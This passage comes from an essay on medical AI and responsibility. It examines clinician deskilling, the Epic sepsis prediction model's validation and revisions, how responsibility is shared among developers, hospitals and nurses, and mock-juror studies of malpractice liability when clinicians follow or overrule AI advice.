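The argument holds even when AI gives good advice about what should be done. A language model might well suggest that a pianist avoid a drug that numbs the fingers, but it has promised her nothing and cannot answer to her if the advice turns out badly. Someone who thinks a machine could one day make and keep a promise to a patient will reject this step, but few people would say that the tools hospitals use now can do so.

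The argument does not establish how much of the medical work a clinician must do personally to keep the promise. In Pellegrino's account, clinicians owe patients competent help, and if software finds more adenomas, competent help includes using it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept this when they say clinicians are obliged to consult the more accurate tool.

The five requirements also mostly protect clinicians' authority and everyone's access to information. A hospital could meet all five on paper and still employ endoscopists who had stopped searching the screen for themselves. The primacy of clinical judgement does little for patients if that judgement has deteriorated, so the principle has to include a duty to maintain it.

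### Does delegation free clinicians for patients?

Those who welcome delegation think that if software finds the polyps and tumours, clinicians can spend their time on the judgement and care that Pellegrino valued most. Omeljančiuk and colleagues concede that AI can give clinicians back time and attention for patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening, MASAI, in which AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The trial did not measure whether patients got longer conversations as a result, and managers could just as well use the time to schedule more scans.

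van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to others. An endoscopist with AI might watch less closely for polyps and take more care to expose every fold of the bowel, which matters because the AI can only mark what the camera shows. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the abilities that staff need when the AI is missing or misleading. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov are less hopeful. They fear that endoscopists wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically, and point out that current devices do not warn a doctor who has left part of the bowel unseen.

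Some lost skills do stop mattering. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive who once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says they no longer need to, because they can deal with many of those complications without opening it.

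The comparison works for skills that serve as a backup. If a cyberattack disables the AI, a hospital might switch to a second system, much as surgeons found another way to repair a bleeding vessel. The comparison works less well for the skill of supervising the AI. A keyhole surgeon can see the bleeding without knowing how to perform the older operation, but an endoscopist who can't recognise a flat polyp can't tell when the AI has missed one.

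Detecting disease and deciding what to do about it are also harder to separate than the optimists suppose. Whether a frail man should have a biopsy depends partly on how suspicious the spot on his lung looks. A doctor who knows only that the software marked the spot can ask him about his fears and hopes, but cannot tell him whether his case is borderline. Delegating detection to AI can free clinicians for judgement only if they keep enough diagnostic skill to know how certain the diagnosis is.

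### When would the role be empty?

A fall in unaided detection does not by itself show that clinicians no longer contribute, because they may still find what the AI misses. Suppose an AI marks 90 of every 100 adenomas, and doctors accept all its correct marks. One endoscopist's unaided detection has dropped from 70 adenomas in 100 to 60, but those 60 include 6 of the 10 that the AI misses, so together they find 96. Another endoscopist still finds 70 unaided but contributes less, because only one of those 70 is among the AI's 10 misses, which brings their total to 91.

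Frequent agreement with the AI is also weak evidence that a clinician's role in diagnosis has become empty, because a clinician will rarely need to override a very good tool. The role would be empty if a clinician using the AI caught none of the errors it would have made alone. If a period of unaided work restored the clinician's contribution, the cause was inattention; otherwise, the clinician has lost the skill. None of the colonoscopy studies measured this. The mammography experiment with eye tracking comes closest, and there the readers' contribution shrank considerably when the AI had missed a cancer but did not disappear.

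A clinician who adds nothing to detection may still have a full role in deciding on treatment. That role would be empty if patients with the same scan but different wishes routinely left with the same plan, even where their wishes should have changed it. For example, if a frail man of eighty and a woman of fifty are both sent for a biopsy and nobody has asked either of them about it, the doctor who signs the referrals has added nothing to the software's recommendation.

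## What part do developers and hospitals play in the chain of responsibility?

When a clinician adds nothing to the software's recommendation, the people who built, bought and configured the software have in effect made the decision. Diligent clinicians also depend on these people, who choose what the software predicts and when it raises an alarm, and who control most of what anyone at the bedside can learn about its mistakes. The Epic sepsis model is a useful case because hundreds of American hospitals have used it and independent researchers have tested it repeatedly.

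Sepsis is hard to recognise early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% rise in deaths, so a warning a few hours ahead could save lives. Epic released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The software calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes from the data in their record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

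### From the developer to the bedside

Epic's developers used a logistic regression for their sepsis model, the same kind of formula as NarxCare's overdose score. To set its weights, they needed to know which past patients had developed sepsis and when. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they included every case that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who studied the model at Michigan, objected that hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently and that clinicians miss some cases. In effect, the model learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when.

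Epic reported in its information sheet for hospitals that its sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic also recommended a range of alert thresholds.

Hospital executives then bought the product, often without much of a separate choice, since hospitals tend to take such models from the company that supplies their records system. A governance committee, if the hospital had one, decided whether to switch the model on and what alert threshold to use. The IT team connected each model input to the right field in the local record. A department head decided who would receive the alerts and how they should respond. A nurse or doctor who saw an alert then had to decide whether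 to examine the patient.

### The Michigan test

In 2021, Singh and other University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 stays at the university's hospitals. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model's area under the curve was 0.63.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes that an alert threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It caught the other 843, so 12% of the alerts were right and staff had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. Clinicians had failed to give timely antibiotics in only 183 of those 843 stays, so the model added something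 to ordinary care in about one alert in 38.

A later Michigan analysis suggests why the model added so little. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), it did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection, and such a score can look accurate in a test but come too late to help.

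Epic had tested the model against its own definition of sepsis and its onset, which the Michigan team thought was the wrong one for patients. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its calculations. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company said that MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, had given antibiotics to emergency patients with sepsis almost an hour faster with the model's help. That claim comes from the seller, but it is compatible with the Michigan result because patients differ between hospitals and the benefit of an alert also depends on who responds to it.

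### What the hospitals could have known

A hospital that read only the information sheet would have expected a fairly good model. To see the problem, someone would have had to ask how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Singh became curious about such products partly because their makers disclosed little about how they worked or performed.

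Hospitals could have tested Epic's model themselves instead of relying on the company's disclosures. The Michigan researchers needed only the model's scores and the hospital's ordinary records, and any large hospital with a few analysts could have done something similar. Testing a model's accuracy on a hospital's own patients, before or during use, is called local validation. The safest way is to run the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians, and later compare the scores with the patients' outcomes.

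Local validation is necessary because a model that performs well at one hospital may perform poorly at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 across independent tests.

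Epic failed to meet the designer's duty not to make checking unduly hard, because it gave a figure without making clear what it meant. Large hospitals that did not test the product failed to meet the user's duty to check it. A nurse who received the alerts had no comparable way to check the product.

### What Epic changed

*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, known as Sepsis-3, which Epic said did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, two years before the first model's release, so Epic or its customers could have tested the model against it before hospitals relied on the alerts.

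The new version of the sepsis model combines many small decision trees instead of using one formula, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, including Michigan's. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version in the same systems. The new version still did well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis.

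The alerts remain a burden. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who set off an alert had sepsis. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch each case that would develop within the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 10% to 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it in that period.

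Dutta and colleagues tested the new version silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, before deciding whether to use it. Epic had fixed the type of model and its inputs. The hospitals matched those inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits. The area under the curve was 0.89 by the Sepsis-3 definition, but it fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop in their comparison with lactate orders, so it is unclear how much the new model still depends on doctors' suspicions.

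The definition of sepsis matters as much as it did in the Michigan dispute. Among the same 198,494 visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases of sepsis by Sepsis-3, 3,881 by the definition that US public health officials use for surveillance, and 2,366 by one based on the government's measure of hospital quality. A hospital must choose a definition before it can measure how many cases the model misses. A hospital that trains the model locally also takes over part of the developer's job. If someone connects an input to the wrong field or trains the model on an unusual year, the hospital is at least partly responsible for the resulting error.

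### Tracing one sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital relied on the information sheet and installed the first version without testing the software. At two in the morning, it raises an alert for a woman recovering from surgery. Her nurse has answered seven alerts this week, all false, and has four other patients to see, so she leaves this one until later. The woman has sepsis and is in shock by the time a doctor examines her.

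The table shows how far each person meets the two parts of the tracing condition, understanding and responsibility. It also shows whether each person could act in time, because someone who understands a danger but can do nothing about it has no control over the outcome. The entries describe what would be typical in such a hospital.

| Person | Knows what the model can and cannot do? | Accepts responsibility for its effects on patients? | Can act in time? |
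|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the labels, the inputs and the company's own test results, but not how the model performs here | For the software, while leaving care to the hospital | Can improve the model within months or years, but cannot help this patient |
| Executive who bought it | Knows the figures on the information sheet | For the hospital as a whole, but probably not for particular alerts | Can refuse or cancel the product, but not overnight |
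| Governance committee | Could know by testing the model, but has not done so | For approving the model | Can change the threshold or switch the model off within days |
| IT team | Knows which data reach the model, but seldom what an error means for patients | For a working connection | Can repair a faulty input once somebody notices it |
| Department head | Knows how staff respond to alerts, but not how many cases the model misses | For care on the ward | Can change the rules for responding before the next shift |
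| Nurse | Knows the patient and knows that most alerts are false, but not when to trust one | For this patient | Can examine her within minutes |

The developer best understands how the model works, the nurse and the department head accept responsibility for patients, and the nurse can act within minutes. No one in the table has all three, so no one both meets the tracing condition and has the power to act on it.

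The nurse comes closest to having all three and would be the easiest person to blame, but her response was not obviously unreasonable. If examining a patient takes ten minutes and one alert in eight is right, she spends 80 minutes for each case of sepsis she finds. If only one alert in 38 concerns a patient whom doctors have not already treated promptly, she spends more than six hours for each patient she helps, and her other patients lose that time. The committee could have learned from a local test that the alerts would put her in this position.

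The nurse's position would have been harder still if the woman's score had stayed below the threshold, as scores did in two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. She would have received no alert, and if she believed the software was monitoring for sepsis, she might have taken that as reassurance.

### Can people pool their understanding?

Requiring one person to understand everything may seem too strict. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic relies on the laboratory to identify the bacteria and on the pharmacist to notice dangerous interactions, and nobody concludes that the treatment is out of control. Perhaps the hospital as a whole can understand the sepsis model even if no member of staff does.

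Separate pieces of knowledge are often useless until somebody combines them. The developer knows that an order for antibiotics raises the score, while the nurse knows that nobody has ordered antibiotics for this woman. Someone who knew both facts would realise that the model is likely to underestimate her risk, and that she is the kind of patient who would benefit most from a warning. If the developer and the nurse never share what they know, nobody has the chance to act on both facts together.

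Tracing is not satisfied by adding together what different people know, as the case of the military programmers and commanders showed. But the responsible person need only be "in a position to understand" the system, so others can do most of the investigating. When a pharmacist phones a doctor to say that two drugs must not be combined, the doctor knows enough to be responsible for the prescription without being taught the pharmacology.

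A governance committee could likewise test the sepsis model and tell the wards that seven alerts in eight are false, that the model misses two cases in three, and that staff should never treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. A nurse who knows this does not need to understand logistic regression. Tracing therefore lets people share the work of understanding, if the conclusions reach someone who accepts responsibility and can act on them. A list of accountable people does not show that the conclusions have reached such a person.

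The responsible person's distance from the patient also matters. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio object to tracing a system back to a distant lawmaker, who cannot answer for one patient's care, and the same objection applies to a developer in another state. If the woman asks why nobody came at two in the morning, a developer can describe how the company chose its labels but does not know what happened to her that night.

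However, this argument cannot rule out everyone who is away from the bedside. The people who restrict an unsupervised retinal screening system to suitable patients can be in control of it without meeting most of those patients. Distance seems to matter because it usually prevents someone from noticing a problem and correcting it. Unlike a lawmaker, a committee can receive reports of false alerts from a ward.

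*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan's own committee switched off the hospital's sepsis alert model in April 2020. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, fever had become a much weaker sign of bacterial sepsis, and the software was raising spurious alerts. The committee understood the fault and had the authority to stop the alerts. It could answer for the decision to use the model, but somebody on the ward still had to answer for each patient. Control over a sepsis alert probably requires a responsible person at both levels and a reliable way for them to inform each other.

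### Three proposals for sharing responsibility

In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue that assessments of responsibility should include developers and safety engineers as well as clinicians. Their example is AI Clinician, an experimental system from Imperial College London that recommends doses of fluid and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis in four-hour blocks. Its designers could not include every relevant factor. Patients lose fluid through sweat and breath, which nobody records electronically, so the system might recommend more fluid for someone whom a doctor can see is already waterlogged.

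Calling such a system advisory does not solve the problem, because doctors must still either work out their own answer each time or accept its advice without checking. Safety engineers traditionally write a safety case, a written argument, based on evidence, that a product is safe enough for a defined use. But a safety case written before installation will be out of date once doctors change their habits in response to the software or a new disease arrives. Habli and colleagues therefore want the assessment to continue for as long as the product is used, with data on how clinicians rely on it.

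The sepsis model supports them on this point, since Michigan could learn little about its own patients from Epic's figures, and the pandemic then changed those patients. Their view of responsibility is less satisfying. They conclude that nobody involved robustly meets the traditional conditions of control and knowledge, so we should revise our idea of moral responsibility. That may be right for a system whose workings nobody can follow. But people could have met the conditions for the first sepsis model by disclosing more and testing the product, and lowering the standard would have excused them from doing so.

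Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, start from the opposite observation, that there are often too many people to hold responsible. They discuss a digital tumour board, software that scores the breast cancer treatment options a meeting of specialists would discuss. If it recommends surgery for a woman who is too frail for it, the error might lie with the developers, the hospital, the doctor who agreed, or the past patient records the software learned from. Even without AI, they note, a German patient harmed by treatment may be able to hold the attending doctor, the head of department and the hospital responsible for different parts of what happened.

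Bleher and Braun call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology. It can lead to the bystander effect, in which each witness to an emergency leaves it to the others to help. In their view, responsibility gaps are not an inevitable result of AI but the product of diffusion that nobody has managed. They recommend three measures:

- designing systems so that people can monitor and control them
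- involving patients and staff in decisions about development and use
- managing faults through complaints procedures, support for those harmed, and arrangements to share the cost of compensation

This describes the sepsis case well. Epic could expect hospitals to adjust the model, hospitals could trust Epic's figures, and each ward could assume that somebody had checked it. But Bleher and Braun deliberately avoid a fixed division of duties, since they think it should vary with the setting and remain open to revision. A hospital that follows their advice still has to name who will test the model and by when, or a participatory process could add more people who assume that somebody else has done it.

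Lang and colleagues argue that when an opaque system causes harm for which nobody is strictly to blame, the people who chose to build and use it should voluntarily take responsibility for it, which they call shared responsibilisation. Under their proposal, hospitals and their clinicians would explain the system's recommendations to patients and answer for any harm. Developers would anticipate errors and correct the system afterwards.

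Lang and colleagues argue that developers, hospitals and clinicians should share the burden of an opaque model's errors because all of them knowingly accepted the risk. The company that sells the model and the hospital that buys it both know that it will sometimes fail for reasons nobody can discover. Lang and colleagues borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's notion of forced supererogation, in which a person must either go beyond the call of duty or do something wrong but blameless. Sharing the burden makes this less harsh on any one person. The radiologist who deferred to the software would apologise for having given the patient a false sense of security, the hospital might help with the family's losses, and the company would use the error to improve its product.

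They also explain why correction matters to people who have already suffered harm. In 2012 a New York hospital sent home a 12-year-old boy who soon died of sepsis. It then introduced a new discharge policy with extra checklists. They argue that the hospital owed this change to the boy and his family as well as to future patients.

Under the proposal, hospitals would be more candid than they usually are, and patients would have somebody to turn to. But people already had a duty to prevent much of the sepsis model's failure. Its developers could inspect the formula, and the problems came from the choice of labels, the presentation of the results and the lack of local testing. Describing responsibility for such failures as something people generously take on makes neglect look like bad luck. Lang and colleagues confine their proposal to what remains after ordinary blame, so hospitals would first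 have to establish what ordinary blame covers.

Their division also fits the new version badly. A developer cannot anticipate errors that depend on one hospital's patients and records, and a hospital that trains the model itself has to share the work of anticipating and correcting them. Accepting responsibility after the harm also doesn't provide the understanding that could have prevented it. Wiliński and Ranisch's *Meaningful Responsibilisation* addresses part of this problem by requiring expertise, as well as a professional role, for taking responsibility in a meaningful way. It warns that doctors could otherwise become scapegoats, and judging by the table, the same applies to nurses.

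### What hospitals do now

American hospitals test their models more than they did a few years ago. A *Health Affairs* analysis of 2023 survey data, published in January 2025, found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models and 61% of those had evaluated them for accuracy, MedTech Dive reported. Only 44% had checked them for bias on their own patients, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

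In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to the newest official figures, published in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025) by ASTP, the US health department's office for technology policy. Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated at least some of their predictive AI for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% monitored it after installation.

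These percentages are lower when only hospitals that check most of their models are counted. In *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, the share that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and for bias from 45% to 56.9%. The study found that 58.1% monitored models after installation, well below ASTP's 79%, probably because this figure also counts only hospitals that monitor all or most of their models. If so, about a fifth of the hospitals that use predictive AI monitor only some of their models, and a nurse cannot tell from an alert whether anyone is monitoring the model that produced it.

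Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and an evaluation could be anything from a silent test on thousands of patients to a reading of the vendor's report. The figures also do not show whether the results reached the wards. This matters because a committee that tests a model and only files the report has not given clinicians what they need to understand it.

Three-quarters of the surveyed hospitals said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. According to HIT Consultant (2025), 66% named a committee or task force and 60% named heads of divisions or departments. This could mean that analysts who understand the model work with department heads who know the patients. It could also mean that responsibility is diffused, with the committee relying on departments to report problems and departments relying on the committee to look for them. The survey results fit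 either explanation, but a hospital could check by asking each body to name the last model it restricted or switched off.

Small hospitals have the most difficulty testing and monitoring AI tools. Healthcare Dive reports that half of critical access hospitals, small facilities far from any other, used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals, and that monitoring such tools takes a lot of labour. Small hospitals also have few patients to test on. The two critical access hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 11,215 visits in about five and a half months, and only 102 of these involved sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. One such hospital would need about 20 years to collect as many visits as the model was trained on. It could test the model on fewer visits, but it would probably learn more by pooling its results with similar hospitals or asking the developer for figures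 from them.

### When the model changes after clinicians have learned it

An update to a model can suddenly make clinicians' knowledge of how it behaves out of date. At the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, a new sepsis model replaced the old one and nothing else about the alert procedure changed. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side first, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. This suggests that a model is easier to test properly before staff rely on it than afterwards.

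Both versions give a score up to 100, but the numbers do not mean the same thing. The Michigan researchers had tested the old version at an alert threshold of 6. With the new version, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Georgia. A doctor who moved between the two health systems could see the same product name and score, and badly misjudge the patient's risk. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis, although it is natural to read it that way.

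An improvement can be wasted if staff do not hear about it. Suppose one in ten of the old alerts was right, and nurses sensibly learned to follow up only 40 in every 100. With the new model, one in four is right. If the nurses keep their old habit and cannot tell the good alerts from the bad, they find 10 of the 25 patients with sepsis in the next 100 alerts and leave 15 until later. New limits can be more dangerous, because staff have no reason to look for them. The new model needs a blood count in the first hour, but the old version did not, so an emergency nurse who had used the old one for years might take a low early score as reassuring.

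A model's performance can change even when nobody updates it. Finlayson and colleagues describe how a routine update to the record system can alter the definition of a variable, so the model receives different information under the same name. Laboratories may also adopt a more sensitive blood test, or hospitals may start recording a diagnosis more often because insurers pay more for it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that the committee monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and that clinicians report when its predictions stop matching their own judgement. Clinicians will report more if the process is easy and somebody tells them what happened as a result.

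Leaving a model unchanged is not a solution, as Michigan's experience in 2020 showed. But *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found that models in clinical use often had no plan for updating them. *From model failure to system harm* recommends that any material change to the model, its data or the software be followed by a new validation proportionate to the change.

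Revalidation shows the committee whether the updated model works, but clinicians also need to know which old assumptions to drop. For the new sepsis model, a one-page notice could tell staff that the scores no longer mean what they did, what share of alerts they should now expect to be right, and that a low score in the first hour means nothing without a blood count. It should also name the person to call when the alerts stop making sense.

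## Does the law give clinicians control or only liability?

If a hospital doesn't tell a nurse how its new sepsis model behaves and she trusts a low early score, her patient may die of untreated sepsis. The family can still sue over the nurse's delay.

Legal liability means that a court or regulator can make someone pay for a harm or punish them for it. In the theory of meaningful human control, a person is morally responsible only if they could understand what the system does and accepted responsibility for its effects. Lawmakers often separate the two on purpose. A hospital generally has to pay for its nurses' mistakes even if its managers did nothing wrong, because the hospital can insure itself and the injured patient needs the money. The hospital's liability doesn't show that its managers controlled what the nurse did.

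Negligence is closer to moral blame, because it is a finding that someone fell short. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States and Germany, a patient has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury. The test for a breach is what a reasonably careful practitioner would have done in the same circumstances. In theory, this test excuses clinicians who had no control, since any careful nurse with the same unexplained score might have waited too.

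In practice, the outcome depends on what judges, jurors and expert witnesses think a careful clinician could have noticed. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith expect courts in England and Wales to find clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects, even though the software contributed to the decision.

### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people in automated systems can protect the technology, much as the front of a car protects the driver by crumpling in a crash. Even if nobody plans it, the blame for a failure falls on the nearest operator, who may have had little control over what the system did.

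One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion was about their errors, and less was about a style of automation that had given them so little practice.

Lawton, Morgan and Porter (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about medical law. Two of them had worked with Habli on the analysis of AI Clinician, the sepsis treatment software. Decision support software usually makes a recommendation, which the clinician checks. Lawton and colleagues argue that this reduces the clinician's role to a sense check, while the law still treats the decision as the clinician's own. Clinicians then absorb liability for a recommendation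 without enough understanding of how the software reached it or enough practical control over it. The three add that harm to a patient can traumatise the clinician, and that a clinician who spends the consultation checking software has less opportunity to find out what the patient wants.

The argument is strongest when the clinician had no way to notice the error, as in the missed-tumour case. It is weaker for a dermatologist who knew that a program did badly on moles under thick hair and still relied on it for one. That dermatologist did not know how the program reached its answer either, but had reason to doubt it, so a negligence claim would be fair. Clinicians therefore become liability sinks only when they are held liable for errors they could not have been expected to catch.

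Doctors' organisations have taken up the phrase "liability sink". According to Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns*, the Medical Protection Society, which defends British doctors accused of wrongdoing, has warned that gaps in UK law leave clinicians as the liability sink for AI errors. The society has an interest in saying so, and courts have decided too few cases about medical AI to show whether it is right. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judge invented cases.

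### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who died after the delay in treatment. Participants read one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

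| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Almost 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors had some reason to judge it more harshly after an AI warning, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning has had an extra chance to catch the bleed. But how useful that chance was depends on how many false warnings the radiologist had to review. Suppose a program flags 100 scans and only ten of them show a bleed. A radiologist who correctly clears the 90 false alarms and wrongly clears one real bleed has used the software fairly well, but the jury hears only about the correct warning that the radiologist dismissed.

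Bernstein thinks people may assume that AI is close to perfect, and says that mock jurors who learned its error rates had more sympathy for radiologists who contradicted it. A hospital that tests its software on its own patients would therefore help its clinicians in court as well as on the ward. However, the jurors became more lenient because they had heard the error rate themselves, so a clinician with no idea how reliable the software was could benefit just as much.

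A radiologist who defers to the AI is in a slightly better legal position than one who had no AI. In the first case 50% of mock jurors would side with the patient's family, compared with 56% in the second. The deferring radiologist's position is much better if the defence presents the error rate, but even then a third of the jurors would side with the family.

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affected judgments of liability. In the experiment, reported in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants judged a case in which the AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist missed it. The radiologist read the scan either once, with the AI's result available, or twice, before and after seeing that result. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of participants held the radiologist liable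 when the radiologist read the scan once, and 53% did when the radiologist read it twice.

Reading the scan first without AI could also give a radiologist more control, because the radiologist forms an opinion before the software can influence it, but only if the hospital allows enough time for two proper readings. The record would contain the same two entries if the radiologist only glanced at the scan before and after opening the AI's result. One of the researchers, the law professor Brian Sheppard, said that hospitals could use such findings when they decide which workflow to require or whether to settle a claim. A manager who chose two readings purely to win lawsuits would have little reason to check that the first one was genuine. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI has missed the abnormality.

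### Does liability push clinicians towards the AI or away from it?

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen predicted that American law would discourage doctors from following AI recommendations that departed from standard care. Because courts tend to favour standard care, a doctor who harmed a patient by following unusual advice would risk liability, while one who ignored the advice would be safe. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this prediction on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In 2023 Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with Americans and added Germans, because a court-appointed medical expert's opinion often decides German malpractice cases.

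The case concerns a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants imagined they were jurors, except the doctors, who imagined they were expert witnesses. All of them rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The analysis included 1,202 American adults, 248 German doctors and 1,358 German adults.

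| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among the Americans, a doctor scored 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. Giving the standard dose added only 0.29 points, so the AI's agreement counted for slightly more than following standard care. For German doctors, the AI's agreement made the most difference when the doctor gave the nonstandard dose, adding 0.76 points.

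Price and his co-authors had expected doctors who followed unusual advice to fare worse than those who rejected it, but participants in neither country judged them more harshly. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not be an obstacle to medical AI. They also think the law gives doctors a strong incentive to accept AI advice that agrees with standard care, and more discretion when the advice differs from it.

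The effects are modest. Average ratings were all above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to think the doctor's decision was reasonable even when the doctor had overruled the AI and departed from the standard dose. The study also used a single hypothetical cancer case, in which the harm had already happened. These studies show which decisions might get a doctor sued, but none measured what clinicians do, so they don't show how often doctors change a decision because of that risk.

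Still, a doctor who knew the results could work out the legally safest course. If either the AI or the radiologist finds a scan suspicious, ordering another test is safer than dismissing the concern, because patients are probably less likely to sue over a needless scan than over a missed cancer. Liability would then push clinicians to follow the AI's warnings and override its reassurances, whether or not the AI is right. Opioid prescribers feel a similar pressure to do less, since refusing a drug is safer for them than prescribing it.

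Fear of a lawsuit can also displace the patient's own reasons. The frail man of eighty might prefer to leave the spot on his lung alone, but a radiologist who imagines explaining a dismissed warning to a jury has a self-protective reason to recommend a biopsy. If the biopsy goes ahead for that reason, the system has tracked the radiologist's reason rather than the patient's.

### Control first, then responsibility

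In *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making*, Beck, Gerndt and colleagues (2024) argue that law and ethics should not make an individual responsible when it would be unjustified, especially if that person does not fully understand how the software arrived at its suggestion or how good its training data were. They also think the people involved may need to be responsible, and to feel responsible, for medicine to maintain its standards. They therefore propose organising the decision so that it becomes acceptable to attribute responsibility to the human in the loop, while respecting the authority of both doctor and patient.

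This proposal puts control before responsibility. A hospital cannot give a doctor control by writing in its policy that the doctor is responsible for the final decision. The policy is fair only once the hospital has given the doctor what control requires. The demand for full understanding seems too strong, since detailed knowledge of where the software fails should be enough. With that change, the proposal provides a good test for regulation: whether a rule gives clinicians the understanding, time and authority they need, or only settles who is held responsible for the harm.

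### What European law requires

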